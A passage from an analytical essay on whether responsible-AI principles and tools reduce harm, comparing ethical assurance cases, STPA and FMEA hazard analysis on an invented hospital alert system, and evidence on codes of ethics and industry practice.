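| The trust will notice a change | A monthly check, with a named person who can suspend the tool | A plan to review the tool regularly |

If everything in the last column were true, the case would look complete, with a claim, an argument and a document in every space. But nobody would have checked whether the tool overlooks sicker patients from the minority group.

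Even the right kind of evidence may be too weak. Suppose the trust examines 400 patients with scores near the cut-off, of whom 40 belong to the minority group. Those 40 have an average of 4.2 chronic conditions and the other 360 have 4.0. The gap is 0.2, so the tool seems to pass. But individual patients vary a great deal. If the standard deviation is 2 in both groups, the uncertainty in the gap, known as its standard error, is:

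√(2²/40 + 2²/360) ≈ 0.33

The usual 95 per cent confidence interval extends about twice that distance on either side of the result, from −0.45 to 0.85. The true gap could therefore be nearly three times the permitted margin. To rule out a gap above 0.3 with the same averages and the same mix of patients, the trust would need records for about 1,700 minority patients near the cut-off. A single trust might not have that many. If so, it should make a weaker claim or pool its records with those of other hospitals.

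A poorly chosen definition in the context can also make the case meaningless. If the trust had defined fairness as equal future cost at equal scores, it could have supplied excellent evidence for a tool with the same fault as the American one. *A safety-case approach to the ethics of autonomous vehicles* proposes a related method and acknowledges this limit. Its "ethics assurance case" demonstrates that design and safety decisions reflect an identified ethical position, but not that the position is a good one, and passengers may disagree with the manufacturer about that.

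Choosing the property claims is also difficult. *AI Safety Assurance*, an online guide to building these cases, calls it the most challenging step because developers and others have to work out together what might go wrong. People who want their project to go ahead may also notice supporting evidence more readily than contrary evidence. A reviewer can counter this by asking what result would have made the team withdraw each claim. The team should be able to answer for the evidence in the first column of the table, but would struggle to do so for the evidence in the second.

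Ethical assurance still exposes the gap between a principle and its evidence better than the other two proposals do. A reader of a completed questionnaire may not know how the answers are supposed to make the system safe. An assurance case sets out that reasoning, so a doctor who knows that some sick patients avoid hospitals can point to the claim that fails.

### Evidence that these tools reduce harm

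The clearest test would compare the number of harms from similar projects with and without one of these tools. None of the three proposals came with such a comparison. The case studies for the question bank show how teams can use it, but not whether using it made anyone better off.

Raji and colleagues cite the record of other industries. Commercial aviation has about one accident for every two million flights. They say checklists have been proven to improve safety, but they attribute the overall record to years of joint work by manufacturers, airlines, governments and regulators. American law also requires medical device makers to maintain procedures for controlling design. These examples support audits and records that somebody has the power to enforce more than they support voluntary ones.

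There is better evidence for public audits of AI products. A 2018 audit found that commercial software for classifying faces by gender made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the products again in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). All three companies named in the first audit had released new versions, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31.4 and 22.5 per cent for this group.

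That comparison suggests that the audit made a difference, though five companies are a small sample and those in the first audit may have been planning improvements anyway. The comparison also covers only errors on a test, and more accurate face analysis could harm people if the police misuse it. The repair of the American health-risk tool was similar. Outside researchers measured a disparity, and the manufacturer then confirmed that a new target would reduce it. In both cases, somebody measured a specific bad outcome and published the result, neither of which a team has to do to complete a private self-assessment.

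The Ada Lovelace Institute's *AI assurance* (2023) concludes that identifying and assessing risks "alone does not ensure risks are avoided". It recommends combining assessments with independent audits and oversight, agreeing on standards, and giving organisations incentives to assess risks to society. It also calls for case studies of risk assessment in practice.

Better forms would not supply missing information about an AI tool. *The AI Safety Paradox* (2026), from the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity concerned with engineering safety, reviews research on AI adoption. In *An end to end view of AI safety*, the foundation reports that organisations buying or deploying AI tools often lack the information they need for a meaningful risk assessment, partly because suppliers do not disclose where their training data came from. A hospital without that information could copy the assurance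 case above word for word and still be unable to show that the training data represent its patients.

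## How hazard analysis turns an undesired outcome into a requirement

Even if a supplier gave a hospital every document it asked for, the hospital's staff would still have to work out what could go wrong on their own wards. Safety engineers do this with methods known as hazard analysis. They start with an undesired outcome, work back to the conditions that could lead to it, and turn those conditions into testable requirements.

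Two of these methods, Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), come up often in discussions of AI. Engineers have used FMEA since the 1940s, on military equipment and later in the Apollo programme. They list the parts of a system, consider how each could fail, and rank the failures. Leveson developed the theory behind STPA in the early 2000s, when software had made systems so complicated that an accident could happen without any part failing. She and John Thomas published an STPA handbook in 2018.

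### STPA on a hospital ward

Suppose a hospital is planning a system to alert staff when a patient's condition deteriorates. A model reads each patient's vital signs, such as pulse and blood pressure, from the electronic record. When its risk score passes a threshold, the software sends an alert to a nurse's phone. The nurse examines the patient and calls a doctor if necessary. This hospital and its figures are invented, but *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) presents a similar analysis of a real Dutch project to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in premature babies.

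In the first of STPA's four steps, the team lists losses and hazards and decides where the system ends. The system should include whatever the hospital has some control over, which here means the software, phones, staffing and ward procedures, but not the course of a patient's disease. The team identifies three losses: a patient dies or suffers lasting injury because treatment came too late (L1), treatment harms a patient who did not need it (L2), and other patients miss care because staff are busy elsewhere (L3). It then identifies hazards that could lead to these losses and turns each hazard into a constraint that forbids it.

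| Hazard | Losses | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| H1: A patient is deteriorating and no clinician who could act knows | L1 | A nurse must examine the patient within 15 minutes of the first abnormal reading |
| H2: Nurses are answering alerts about stable patients while others wait | L1, L3 | False alerts must not take up more than 20 minutes of a nurse's shift |
| H3: A doctor is treating a patient for a deterioration that is not happening | L2 | A doctor must examine the patient before ordering treatment because of an alert |

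A reviewer could check the ward's records against these constraints. But the team does not yet know how the ward might break them.

The analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls whom. A controller is a person, organisation or device that acts on something else. It acts according to its process model, the information or beliefs it has about the situation, which feedback keeps up to date.

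| Controller | Control action | Feedback | What its process model has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital managers | Set staffing levels and response times | Incident reports and monthly figures | How busy the ward is |
| Technical team | Sets the alert threshold and updates the model | Records of alerts and of what happened to patients | How well the model works on current patients |
| Alert software | Sends an alert | Vital signs and the nurse's acknowledgement | Each patient's condition and which nurse is on duty |
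| Nurse | Examines the patient and calls the doctor | What she sees and measures | What the alert means |
| Doctor | Orders tests and treatment | Test results and the patient's response | The diagnosis |

In the sepsis study, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon drew this diagram in two ways, because the software's place in it depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore the software's alert, the alert is only feedback to them. If the hospital requires them to use it, the software in effect controls the doctors, and whoever sets the alert threshold shares responsibility for their decisions.

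According to Leveson, accidents often happen when a controller's process model does not match reality. Dobbe applies this idea to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used an algorithm to classify families by risk and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many of those accused fell deep into debt. Dobbe argues that the process model left out what a false accusation would do to a household. Including that effect would have given the designers a reason to require proper legal protection for families who disputed the result.

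In the third step, the team takes each control action and considers four ways in which it could lead to a hazard. For the alert, they are:

| Type of unsafe control action | Example | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Not providing the action | The software sends no alert while a patient is deteriorating | H1 |
| Providing the action | The software sends an alert about a stable patient while the nurse is dealing with an emergency | H2 |
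| Wrong timing or order | The alert arrives two hours after the readings became abnormal | H1 |
| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The software stops repeating an alert before anyone has acknowledged it | H1 |

The team has to record the context because the same action can be safe at one time and dangerous at another. A false alert does little harm on a quiet night but a great deal while another patient's heart is stopping. The team would then ask the same four questions about the nurse, the doctor, the technical team and the managers. Rismani, Dobbe and Moon analyzed how doctors would use the sepsis alert and found 12 unsafe control actions, including ordering a blood test too late and prescribing treatment too early.

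Finally, the team looks for loss scenarios, the circumstances that could lead to an unsafe control action. Typical causes are missing feedback, a mistaken process model or a poor decision rule. The table gives five reasons nobody might respond to a deteriorating patient, with a constraint and a test for each.

| Loss scenario | Safety constraint | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has measured a patient's blood pressure for ten hours, and the software treats the old reading as current | The software must warn the nurse when any vital sign is more than four hours old | Enter old readings for a test patient |
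| The alert goes to a nurse who has just finished her shift | If nobody acknowledges an alert within five minutes, the software must send it to the nurse in charge | Send test alerts at shift changes |
| The nurse ignores an alert because her last ten were false | At least one alert in three must be correct each month | Compare the alerts with patients' records |
| The technical team raises the threshold after complaints, and nobody tells the ward | The senior nurse must approve every change to the threshold | Compare the software's change log with her approvals |
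| The model performs badly on patients whose illness was rare in the training data | The model must detect at least 80 of every 100 deteriorating patients in each main group of illnesses | Run it on recent records from each group |

The team would then repeat the analysis, because a new constraint can create a new hazard. If the software sends every unanswered alert to the nurse in charge, for example, it could overwhelm her during an emergency.

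### What "be reliable" would have told the same team

Suppose the team had started instead from the principle that the system should be reliable. Leslie defines a reliable system as one that behaves exactly as its designers intended. The team would probably measure how often the model detects deterioration in old records, and check that the server keeps running and the phones receive messages. These tests might uncover the fifth scenario if the records included enough patients with the rare illness. In the other four, the software does what its designers intended, so it could pass every test.

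A team that tries to maximise one kind of reliability can make the ward less safe. Suppose 100 patients deteriorate, and the hospital can choose between two alert thresholds.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating patients who trigger an alert | 90 | 80 |
| False alerts | 900 | 160 |
| Share of alerts that nurses answer in time | 60 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Deteriorating patients whom nurses reach in time because of an alert | 54 | 72 |

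The model detects more deteriorating patients at the lower threshold, but only one alert in 11 is correct, and the nurses cannot keep up. At the higher threshold, the nurses reach 18 more patients in time. An engineer who tested only the model would wrongly choose the lower threshold, because the test data does not include how the nurses respond.

Dobbe reports Leveson's general lesson that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Aircraft can fly safely even though weather forecasts are sometimes wrong, because pilots train for sudden changes and receive new measurements as they fly. Conversely, no component had to break for a Tesla using its Autopilot feature to hit a truck crossing a Florida road in May 2016, killing the Tesla's driver, Joshua Brown. American investigators found that Tesla had not designed the system to recognise a truck crossing the car's path,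 and that the design allowed a driver to stop paying attention for long periods. On Dobbe's reading, the missing constraint was either that the car must detect crossing traffic or that drivers must not be able to use Autopilot where such traffic could appear.

A team following Leslie's guide would test the software and also carry out an impact assessment. The assessment could bring nurses into the discussion, and a nurse would probably mention false alarms quickly. But the guide doesn't ensure that this happens, whereas a team using STPA has to consider how the nurse responds because the nurse is in the diagram.

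STPA does not supply the figures, however. Clinicians would still have to decide whether five minutes is too long and how many false alerts are too many. The guideline for AI developers that accompanies *From Silos to Systems* stops at loss scenarios and treats writing the requirements as beyond its scope. A team that followed only this guideline would have a much better list of dangers than Leslie's form would give it, but would still have to write the requirements itself.

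### FMEA and the trouble with multiplying ranks

An STPA can produce dozens of scenarios without indicating which to deal with first. FMEA ranks the failures it identifies. The team lists what each part or step is supposed to do and how it could go wrong, then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detection. Severity is how bad the effect is, and occurrence is how often the failure is likely to happen. A 10 for detection means staff are least likely to notice the failure in time. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number.

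| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed alert | 9 | 4 | 7 | 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 |
| False alert | 4 | 7 | 2 | 4 × 7 × 2 = 56 |

A missed alert could lead to a patient's death, and it is hard to detect because nobody notices when a message fails to arrive. False alerts are more common, but the nurse discovers the mistake as soon as she examines the patient. The team would therefore work on missed alerts first. If nurses also checked every patient at fixed times, the detection rating might fall from 7 to 3 and the risk priority number to 108.

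The team has to agree on whether a high detection rating means that a failure is easy or hard to detect. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2022) describes a scale on which 10 means detection is most likely. Multiplying the other ratings by a rating on that scale would give higher priority to the failures that staff notice most easily, which is the reverse of what the hospital needs.

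Even with the scale the right way round, the product of the ratings can mislead. Suppose the software occasionally adds one patient's readings to another patient's record, a fault rated 9 for severity, 2 for occurrence and 4 for detection. Suppose it also often sends the same alert twice, a fault rated 3, 6 and 4. Both products are 72, so a fault that could kill someone gets the same priority as a nuisance.

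The ratings are ranks, so a severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3 but not necessarily three times as bad. If the hospital changed its severity ratings for these two failures to 10 and 2, their order of severity would stay the same, but their risk priority numbers would become 10 × 2 × 4 = 80 and 2 × 6 × 4 = 48, although nothing on the ward had changed. Ties are also common, because the 1,000 possible combinations of ratings yield only 120 different products. A sensible precaution is to review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, regardless of its risk priority number.

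FMEA also makes it easy to overlook accidents in which no part fails. When an alert reaches a nurse whose shift has ended, the model, the network and the phone have all worked. The team could still find this problem by applying FMEA to the steps of the ward's routine, but only if someone thought to include the change of shift.

### Studies of hazard analysis for AI

Four papers published between 2022 and 2025 examine whether AI developers could use these methods, but none measured whether using them prevented harm.

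Between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning. Eleven were researchers, nine analysts or advisers, eight managers and two engineers. In interviews that mostly lasted about an hour, participants described their current practices and then gave first reactions to FMEA and STPA. Rismani and colleagues concluded that the methods could give useful structure to risk assessment but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace. First reactions are weak evidence of how a method works in use, and a sample with only two engineers provides little evidence about the people who would have to change the software.

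The pace of the industry also came up in Martelaro, Smith and Zilovic (2022), *Exploring Opportunities in Usable Hazard Analysis Processes for AI Engineering*. They approached 37 people through personal connections and referrals, and interviewed eight for half an hour each. Formal hazard analysis was mostly confined to regulated industries such as aerospace and finance. One participant had developed a new method and tried it at a company, which appreciated the thinking but found it too complicated to complete in the time available. Some organisations discouraged staff from looking for hazards because the company could then be blamed for knowing about them. Eight interviews are too few to show how common this is, and Martelaro and colleagues suspect that fear of liability also made people reluctant to talk to them.

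They also report a doubt about hazard analysis itself. In 2020, safety researchers led by Rae questioned the usefulness of some methods, partly because nobody had established how professionals use them. Companies seem to carry out the analyses mainly to comply with regulations. Rismani and colleagues are more confident, and credit safety engineering with significant reductions in accidents in fields such as medical devices and aerospace. These views are compatible because regulators in those fields also inspect products and investigate accidents, so the safety record does not show how much the analysis contributed. Critics who hold responsible AI frameworks to the standard of safety engineering should accept that the evidence for its individual methods is weaker than its reputation suggests.

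Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three systems: the sepsis alert, a Canadian project to control insulin doses with reinforcement learning, and text-to-image software that artists use to make storyboards. For the medical systems, the lead author based her analyses on published research and conversations with developers. For the image software, she used eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants. Her co-authors reviewed the results, and she checked the hazards against the research literature and with experts.

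Some of the findings would be useful to a development team. The training data for the sepsis model might include measurements taken only because a doctor already suspected an infection. A model that relied on them could score well in tests but warn doctors too late to be useful. In the insulin project, the control diagram had no direct feedback from the patient to the pump or the learning algorithm. Her glucose monitor was the only source of information, so she could not tell the system that something felt wrong.

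Rismani, Dobbe and Moon conclude that STPA's steps work for AI with some changes. Analysts should include the loss of things such as privacy and creativity, and should repeat the analysis when developers retrain a model or people find new uses for it. But another analyst might have found different hazards. The researchers acknowledge that an analyst's values and assumptions affect the result, and recommend that several people do the analysis and compare their lists. They did not compare their own list with the results of a responsible AI checklist or with later accidents. Doctors were also not yet using the sepsis model, which ran in the background for research.

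That would add work to a method that companies already find slow. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) tried to save labour by having a language model do much of the listing. They used GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to analyse an app that recommends walking trails. The analysis produced 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards, and the researchers merged the hazards into 50 with the model's help. Analysing all the losses took a few minutes and cost less than two dollars.

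One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or during dangerous conditions. Hong and colleagues say they would not have anticipated this without the analysis, although the navigation app that sent drivers towards a fire in Los Angeles was a clear precedent. They chose three other hazards to design safeguards for: poor personalisation, the lack of a monitoring dashboard, and the lack of a way for users to withdraw consent. They meant these only as illustrations, but they left out the hazard most likely to kill a walker. Leveson defines a hazard as a dangerous condition, so the lack of a dashboard is a missing safeguard rather than a hazard.

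The later steps were more convincing. When the researchers examined their own plan for a dashboard, they realised that nothing in it ensured an operator would check the dashboard regularly or keep responding to its notifications. This is a position paper with one worked example and no participants, so it cannot show whether ordinary developers would notice the same flaw. It does show that a long list of hazards now takes very little effort to produce. Choosing the important ones still requires people who understand the system and have time to think about it.

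### Whether safety needs both outcomes and methods

The third premise of the criticism is that a basis for safety needs specified outcomes and engineering methods. The hospital ward example supports both parts. If the team had not listed late treatment as a loss, it would have had no reason to care where an alert goes at the end of a shift. If it had listed the loss but had no method, it would have known only that patients must not die for lack of attention, which every hospital already knows. Habli argues in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* that AI safety will probably not make fast or lasting progress until people agree on what counts as using AI safely, which supports the need for specified outcomes.

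Another of Leveson's lessons, according to Dobbe, is that systems tend to drift towards greater risk, especially when an organisation is trying to cut costs. A year after the launch, the hospital might leave a nursing post unfilled. The remaining nurses would answer fewer alerts in time, even though nobody had changed the software or relaxed a constraint. To prevent this, the hospital needs, as well as outcomes and methods, someone who watches for such changes and has the authority to act on them.

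Dobbe's accident cases also support this. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the person meant to take over in an emergency looked at her phone. Investigators identified her inattention as the probable cause, but also criticised Uber's risk assessment, its supervision of test drivers and its safety culture. Aviation has a much stronger safety culture than the AI industry, but Boeing still bypassed checks on how new engines would affect the 737 MAX's automatic controls, and two of the aircraft crashed. The third premise is therefore correct about what a basis for safety must include, but incomplete, because methods protect people only when organisations are willing to use them and act on the results.

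A guideline can satisfy the premise by referring readers to a method. Leslie refers researchers to TRIPOD for reporting prediction models, and he could likewise have told teams building high-stakes systems to carry out a recognised hazard analysis. That would have taken only a sentence in his guide, though it would have added a good deal of work to each project. The interviews suggest that many companies would skip this work unless a regulator required it.

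### Models with no fixed use

The alert software has one job, so the team can work through its possible errors. Dobbe (2025) argues that general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, are hard to analyze this way. His brief, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, responds to the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review of the risks of such models, and concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

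Dobbe argues that safety is a property of a whole system of people, technology and rules, so a claim that a model is safe has no meaning until someone specifies where and how people will use it. He also cites what Leveson calls the curse of flexibility. Physical materials force engineers to keep machines fairly simple, but software has no such limits, so developers can keep adding functions until nobody understands what the software should do or must not do. Dobbe regards generative AI as the extreme case, because even its developers cannot explain much of how the models work internally.

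If safety depends on context, a general-purpose model is neither safe nor unsafe by itself. The same is true of steel cable, but lift makers buy it without difficulty because the manufacturer can state how much weight it will hold. The curse of flexibility is a more serious problem because it implies that an AI developer cannot give customers a comparable figure. Suppose the hospital replaced its alert with a general-purpose assistant that read patients' notes and advised nurses in free text. The team could ask STPA's four questions about sending an alert, but they could not ask them about every piece of advice the assistant might give.

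One reply is to restrict what the model can do. The hospital could have the assistant choose one of three risk levels and use ordinary software to block any other output. The model would still be opaque, but the team could analyse its role on the ward much as it analysed the alert. Dobbe's work with Rismani and Moon offers some support. They found that "use of the demo" was too vague a boundary for analysing text-to-image software, so they instead studied how an artist produces and publishes a particular output, such as a storyboard. With that narrower boundary, they could identify points of control in the artist's prompts, the safety filters and the decision to publish. Dobbe would still prefer simpler models in many safety-critical settings, and he is probably right about reading vital signs.

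But this reply only helps where an organisation has taken responsibility for a particular use. When someone at home describes her chest pain to a chatbot and asks whether to call an ambulance, no hospital has analysed the system she is part of. The developer could analyse it, but would have to do the same for an enormous number of other uses.

A different reply is that some dangers of a model do not depend on a particular use. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls safety in a context of use "downstream", as when engineers assess a self-driving car for certain roads, speed limits and weather. "Upstream" safety concerns dangers of the model itself, such as its ability to evade human control or explain how to make a bomb. A developer cannot list everything people will ask a chatbot, but it can specify that the chatbot must not give anyone working instructions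 for a bomb.

A developer can do a hazard analysis for a bombing that its model might contribute to, because analysts using STPA draw the boundary around whatever an organisation has some control over. A developer has some control over how it trains the model, how it monitors accounts and whether it releases the model at all. Dobbe could answer that a model's output leads to a bombing only if a person with materials and a target acts on it, and that nobody can guarantee what the model will produce. Both points are true, but neither prevents the analysis. It would cover only part of the route to the harm, just as the hospital's analysis leaves out the disease.

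*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, sets out a structured safety argument for both narrow AI and general-purpose models. BIG stands for "balanced, integrated and grounded". The paper considers the whole system, as Dobbe demands, but does not share his conclusion that general-purpose models cannot be part of a safe one. The argument still needs evidence to support it, which would be much harder to collect for a chatbot with millions of users than for a hospital ward.

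In his 2022 chapter, Dobbe wrote that it would be naive to expect the methods to transfer easily, given how flexible AI systems are and how many ways they can fail. He suggested that trying to write down the constraints could help people decide when not to use AI. If the hospital's team cannot specify what the free-text assistant must never advise, or how a nurse would notice if it did, the team has a good reason to keep the assistant off the ward.

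## Whether ethical principles change what developers do

Even if a hospital wrote the right constraints for its alerts, its managers could ignore those constraints. Regulators tested whether Volkswagen's diesel cars met numerical limits on pollution, but the company's software detected the test and kept emissions within the limits only while it lasted. Engineers raised objections with their managers but did not tell the authorities. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) reports that the scandal had cost Volkswagen $30 billion by 2017 and led to an estimated 59 early deaths in the United States.

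Those limits were as precise as critics of responsible AI frameworks could ask for. A guideline could likewise name every undesired outcome and recommend a good way to prevent each one without binding anyone.

### What medicine has and AI development lacks

Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, explains the problem by comparing AI development with medicine. AI guidelines have settled on principles much like those of medical ethics, but he argues that medicine's principles work because of the institutions around them. He finds that AI development lacks common aims backed by fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and legal and professional accountability.

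A fiduciary duty is an obligation to act in someone else's interests. Doctors owe one to their patients, and although the two may disagree about treatment, both want the patient to get better. The developer of a risk tool works for a company that sells the tool to a court, which uses it on a defendant. These parties may want different things, and the company's fiduciary duty is to its shareholders. Mittelstadt acknowledges that hospitals need money too and that private firms develop many treatments, but he argues that strict regulation protects patients from the pursuit of profit and that nothing comparable covers AI. This has barely changed. The EU's AI Act will require developers of high-risk systems to examine their data for bias, but that is much weaker than a duty to put the defendant's interests before the customer's.

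Medicine has also spent a long time working out what a good doctor does. The American Medical Association published its first code in 1847 and has kept revising it, and the Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on human beings. AI developers come from many disciplines, share no such history, and may never see the people their decisions hurt. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies and found that recent ones describe specialised jobs, such as AI ethics specialist. Unlike the standards of the medical profession, which no hospital can abolish, these jobs last only as long as the company chooses to keep them.

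AI companies could adopt existing norms from other fields instead of waiting for AI-specific ones. In *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks*, Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues (2025) recommend international human rights standards, which courts and United Nations bodies have interpreted for decades. Four of the five authors worked at Google, but the group calls its article aspirational, so it is not evidence that Google or anyone else follows this approach.

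Mittelstadt points out that doctors rarely reason directly from principles. They follow hospital policies and precedents that ethics committees and professional boards have developed from those principles. AI developers have to turn "fairness" into a requirement by themselves, and general agreement on the word doesn't justify the particular requirement they choose. More methods exist now than in 2019, including internal audits, question banks and ethical assurance. None of these came with evidence that it reduces harm, so they still aren't what Mittelstadt calls "proven" methods.

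Accountability has changed most, at least in law. Unlike a doctor, who can lose her licence for negligence, a programmer can keep working after being expelled from a professional body. *The Different Faces of AI Ethics Across the World* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) listed 20 laws that put AI principles into effect, the oldest from 1974. They covered matters such as privacy, credit records and online falsehoods, and none was specifically about AI. The EU has since passed a law specifically about AI, but its duties for high-risk systems have not yet taken effect. It puts those duties on organisations and does not license the people who work for them.

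The comparison may overstate how well medicine puts its principles into practice. The doctors who used the American health-risk tool met Mittelstadt's four conditions: they had a duty to their patients, a long professional history, established procedures and licences they could lose. They corrected little of the tool's bias, probably because they could not see that it was ranking patients by cost. The conditions give people reasons to act on faults they know about, but don't help them find hidden ones.

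### The experiment on the ACM code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, says that its code of ethics should serve as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara and colleagues tested whether it does with 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals who had at least five years' experience. Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. They read 11 short scenarios about issues such as collecting users' data and being honest with customers, and for each one they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. Seven of the scenarios came from dilemmas that programmers had posted online.

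The researchers randomly assigned participants to two groups. They told one group that the company's culture rested on the ACM code, showed them a short version and gave them a link to the full text. They told the other group only that the culture rested on strong ethical standards. The groups' answers did not differ significantly on any vignette, among either students or professionals.

One vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Of the 49 professionals who had seen the code of ethics, 21 were willing to write software that would evade a test, compared with 21 of the 56 who had not seen it. Knowing about the scandal seemed to matter more. None of the 19 students who mentioned it afterwards would have written the software, but 12 of the other 44 would have. This is encouraging for teachers who use case studies, although students who follow the news may differ from their classmates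 in other ways.

The experiment is weaker evidence against codes than people often take it to be. If professionals were evenly split on a question, groups of this size would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 27 percentage points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. The experiment would probably have missed the effect of a code that changed the mind of one developer in ten. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment tested whether a detailed code adds anything to a general appeal. Participants also reported only what they would do, with no manager or deadline pushing them to do otherwise.

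Hagendorff (2020) nevertheless cites the study in *AI virtues* when he writes that codes "are proven to have no significant effect". A null result from a small sample cannot prove that, and the ACM code is a general computing code, not a responsible AI framework.

Research on whether codes of ethics change behaviour in other professions is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several experiments in which people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt relies on a meta-analysis, a study that pools earlier results, which found that codes had an effect only where organisations made them part of their culture and actively enforced them. Showing developers a list of principles therefore probably achieves little, though the experiment does not show what an enforced list would do.

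### What happens inside companies

A company can endorse a principle, produce documents about it, change a system because of it, and reduce harm as a result. Most of the evidence is about endorsement and documents.

Developers now say they take ethical principles more seriously. Deng and colleagues found that many developers in studies from 2019 to 2022 had not thought of fairness or explainability as relevant to their work. More recent participants could explain why these things matter. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they described a general shift towards treating AI ethics as important. *Beyond the Algorithm* (2026) cites a survey of AI engineers and lawmakers in 20 countries, which found that transparency, accountability and privacy were widely recognised as core principles, but that few practitioners had any formal education in ethics.

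Documents are plentiful. Tidjon and Khomh compared 100 principles from 29 countries with 121 "implementations" from 14. The implementations were:

| Type | Number |
|---|---|
| Software | 28 |
| Guidelines | 26 |
| Regulations and laws | 20 |
| Algorithmic assessments | 16 |
| Training | 10 |
| Standards | 8 |
| Governance documents | 7 |
| Checklists | 6 |

They concluded that effective tools and practical training were lacking, but their count is still generous. The 26 guidelines include Leslie's 2019 guide, which at least contains procedures, but also Jobin and colleagues' survey of guidelines, which a developer could not implement. The existence of a tool also does not mean that anyone uses it.

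Deng and colleagues found that documentation was often missing before 2023 and has since become more routine. At some companies it counts towards employees' performance targets. Teams also increasingly record failures that users report, which could help them recognise a hazard they had missed. But standards differ between teams, records soon go out of date because models change rapidly, and some practitioners worry that documentation is becoming a compliance exercise.

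There is less evidence of changes to systems. In the earlier studies, developers sometimes found bias by accident, and one organisation told its staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. Since 2023, more practitioners have described regular procedures for fairness testing, and some teams examine their training data for bias while still deciding what to build. That is progress, because the American health-risk tool went wrong at that stage. But a company can run a test and ignore the result. In finance, healthcare and recruitment, organisations often made fairness testing a formal requirement without assigning anyone who knew how to do it.

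The review cannot show whether any of this reduced harm. Deng and colleagues selected studies of people who work on AI in industry and left out those that dealt only with users. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments. People interviewed about their own conduct have a reason to make it sound good. Five of the nine reviewers work at Microsoft, which has its own responsible AI principles, though they report failures as readily as progress. The public audit of face-analysis software, in which outsiders published the error rates, is still better evidence that companies changed their products.

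Sadek, Kallina and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of responsible AI in practice*, looked for reasons why principles have so little effect. A search produced 466 results, from which they collected 13 limitations. They kept the five that were clearly defined and appeared in at least ten sources:

- Abstract principles: developers have to interpret words such as "fairness" themselves, often without any training in how to do so.
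- Narrow and contradictory values: most guidelines come from the United States and Europe, and their principles can conflict with one another or with the company's business.
- Lack of metrics: companies measure speed and accuracy, so an employee who slows a project down to check for harm appears to be doing the job badly.
- Fragmented development: many teams and outside workers, including the people who label data, contribute to one system, and each can assume that ethics is someone else's task.
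- No internal advocacy or accountability: companies act mainly because of regulation or fear of scandal.

The number of sources that mention an obstacle is a poor guide to its importance, because writers on a subject repeat one another. Still, the list suggests that clearer guidelines would not be enough. A precise limit on errors would make a principle less abstract and easier to measure, but the employee would still need a manager who accepted the delay.

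One of their examples is Meta, which promised users "Transparency & Control". Full control might let people avoid posts that keep them scrolling against their own interests, which would cost the company advertising revenue. Meta instead provided a button labelled "Why am I seeing this?". It could truthfully say that it had acted on its principle, while having chosen the version that interfered least with its business.

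### The charge that voluntary principles delay regulation

Some critics think such promises do more harm than good because they give governments a reason to put off legislation. Mittelstadt finds this view "difficult to dismiss". A company pays nothing to sign a code without enforceable obligations, and signing improves its reputation. Hagendorff reports that harsher critics compare tech companies' ethics programmes to the tobacco industry's attempts to clean up its image, and say that tech companies also fund research to ward off binding laws.

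The charge is that companies publish ethical principles to avoid regulation, and that the principles delay it. Vague principles don't establish the motive, because a company that sincerely wanted to do right but had not worked out how would probably publish them too. A wish to protect companies also can't explain all such documents, since private companies issued only 19 of the 84 in the 2019 survey. To show that principles delay regulation, a critic would have to identify a law that some government would have passed sooner without them. Neither Mittelstadt nor Hagendorff does this. The charge is plausible for some industry codes, but they haven't shown that it is true.

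Defenders reply that ethical principles helped bring about legislation, and the European Union is their best example. The Commission's expert group published its ethics guidelines in 2019, the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the Act's preamble refers to the guidelines. Mittelstadt had written that the approach could count as a success if AI ethics produced a unified regulatory framework with clear fiduciary duties towards users and the people whose data a system uses. The EU now has the framework but not the fiduciary duties, so by his standard this is a partial success. The order of events doesn't prove that the guidelines caused the law, and in Britain, Leslie's 2019 guide is still guidance rather than law.

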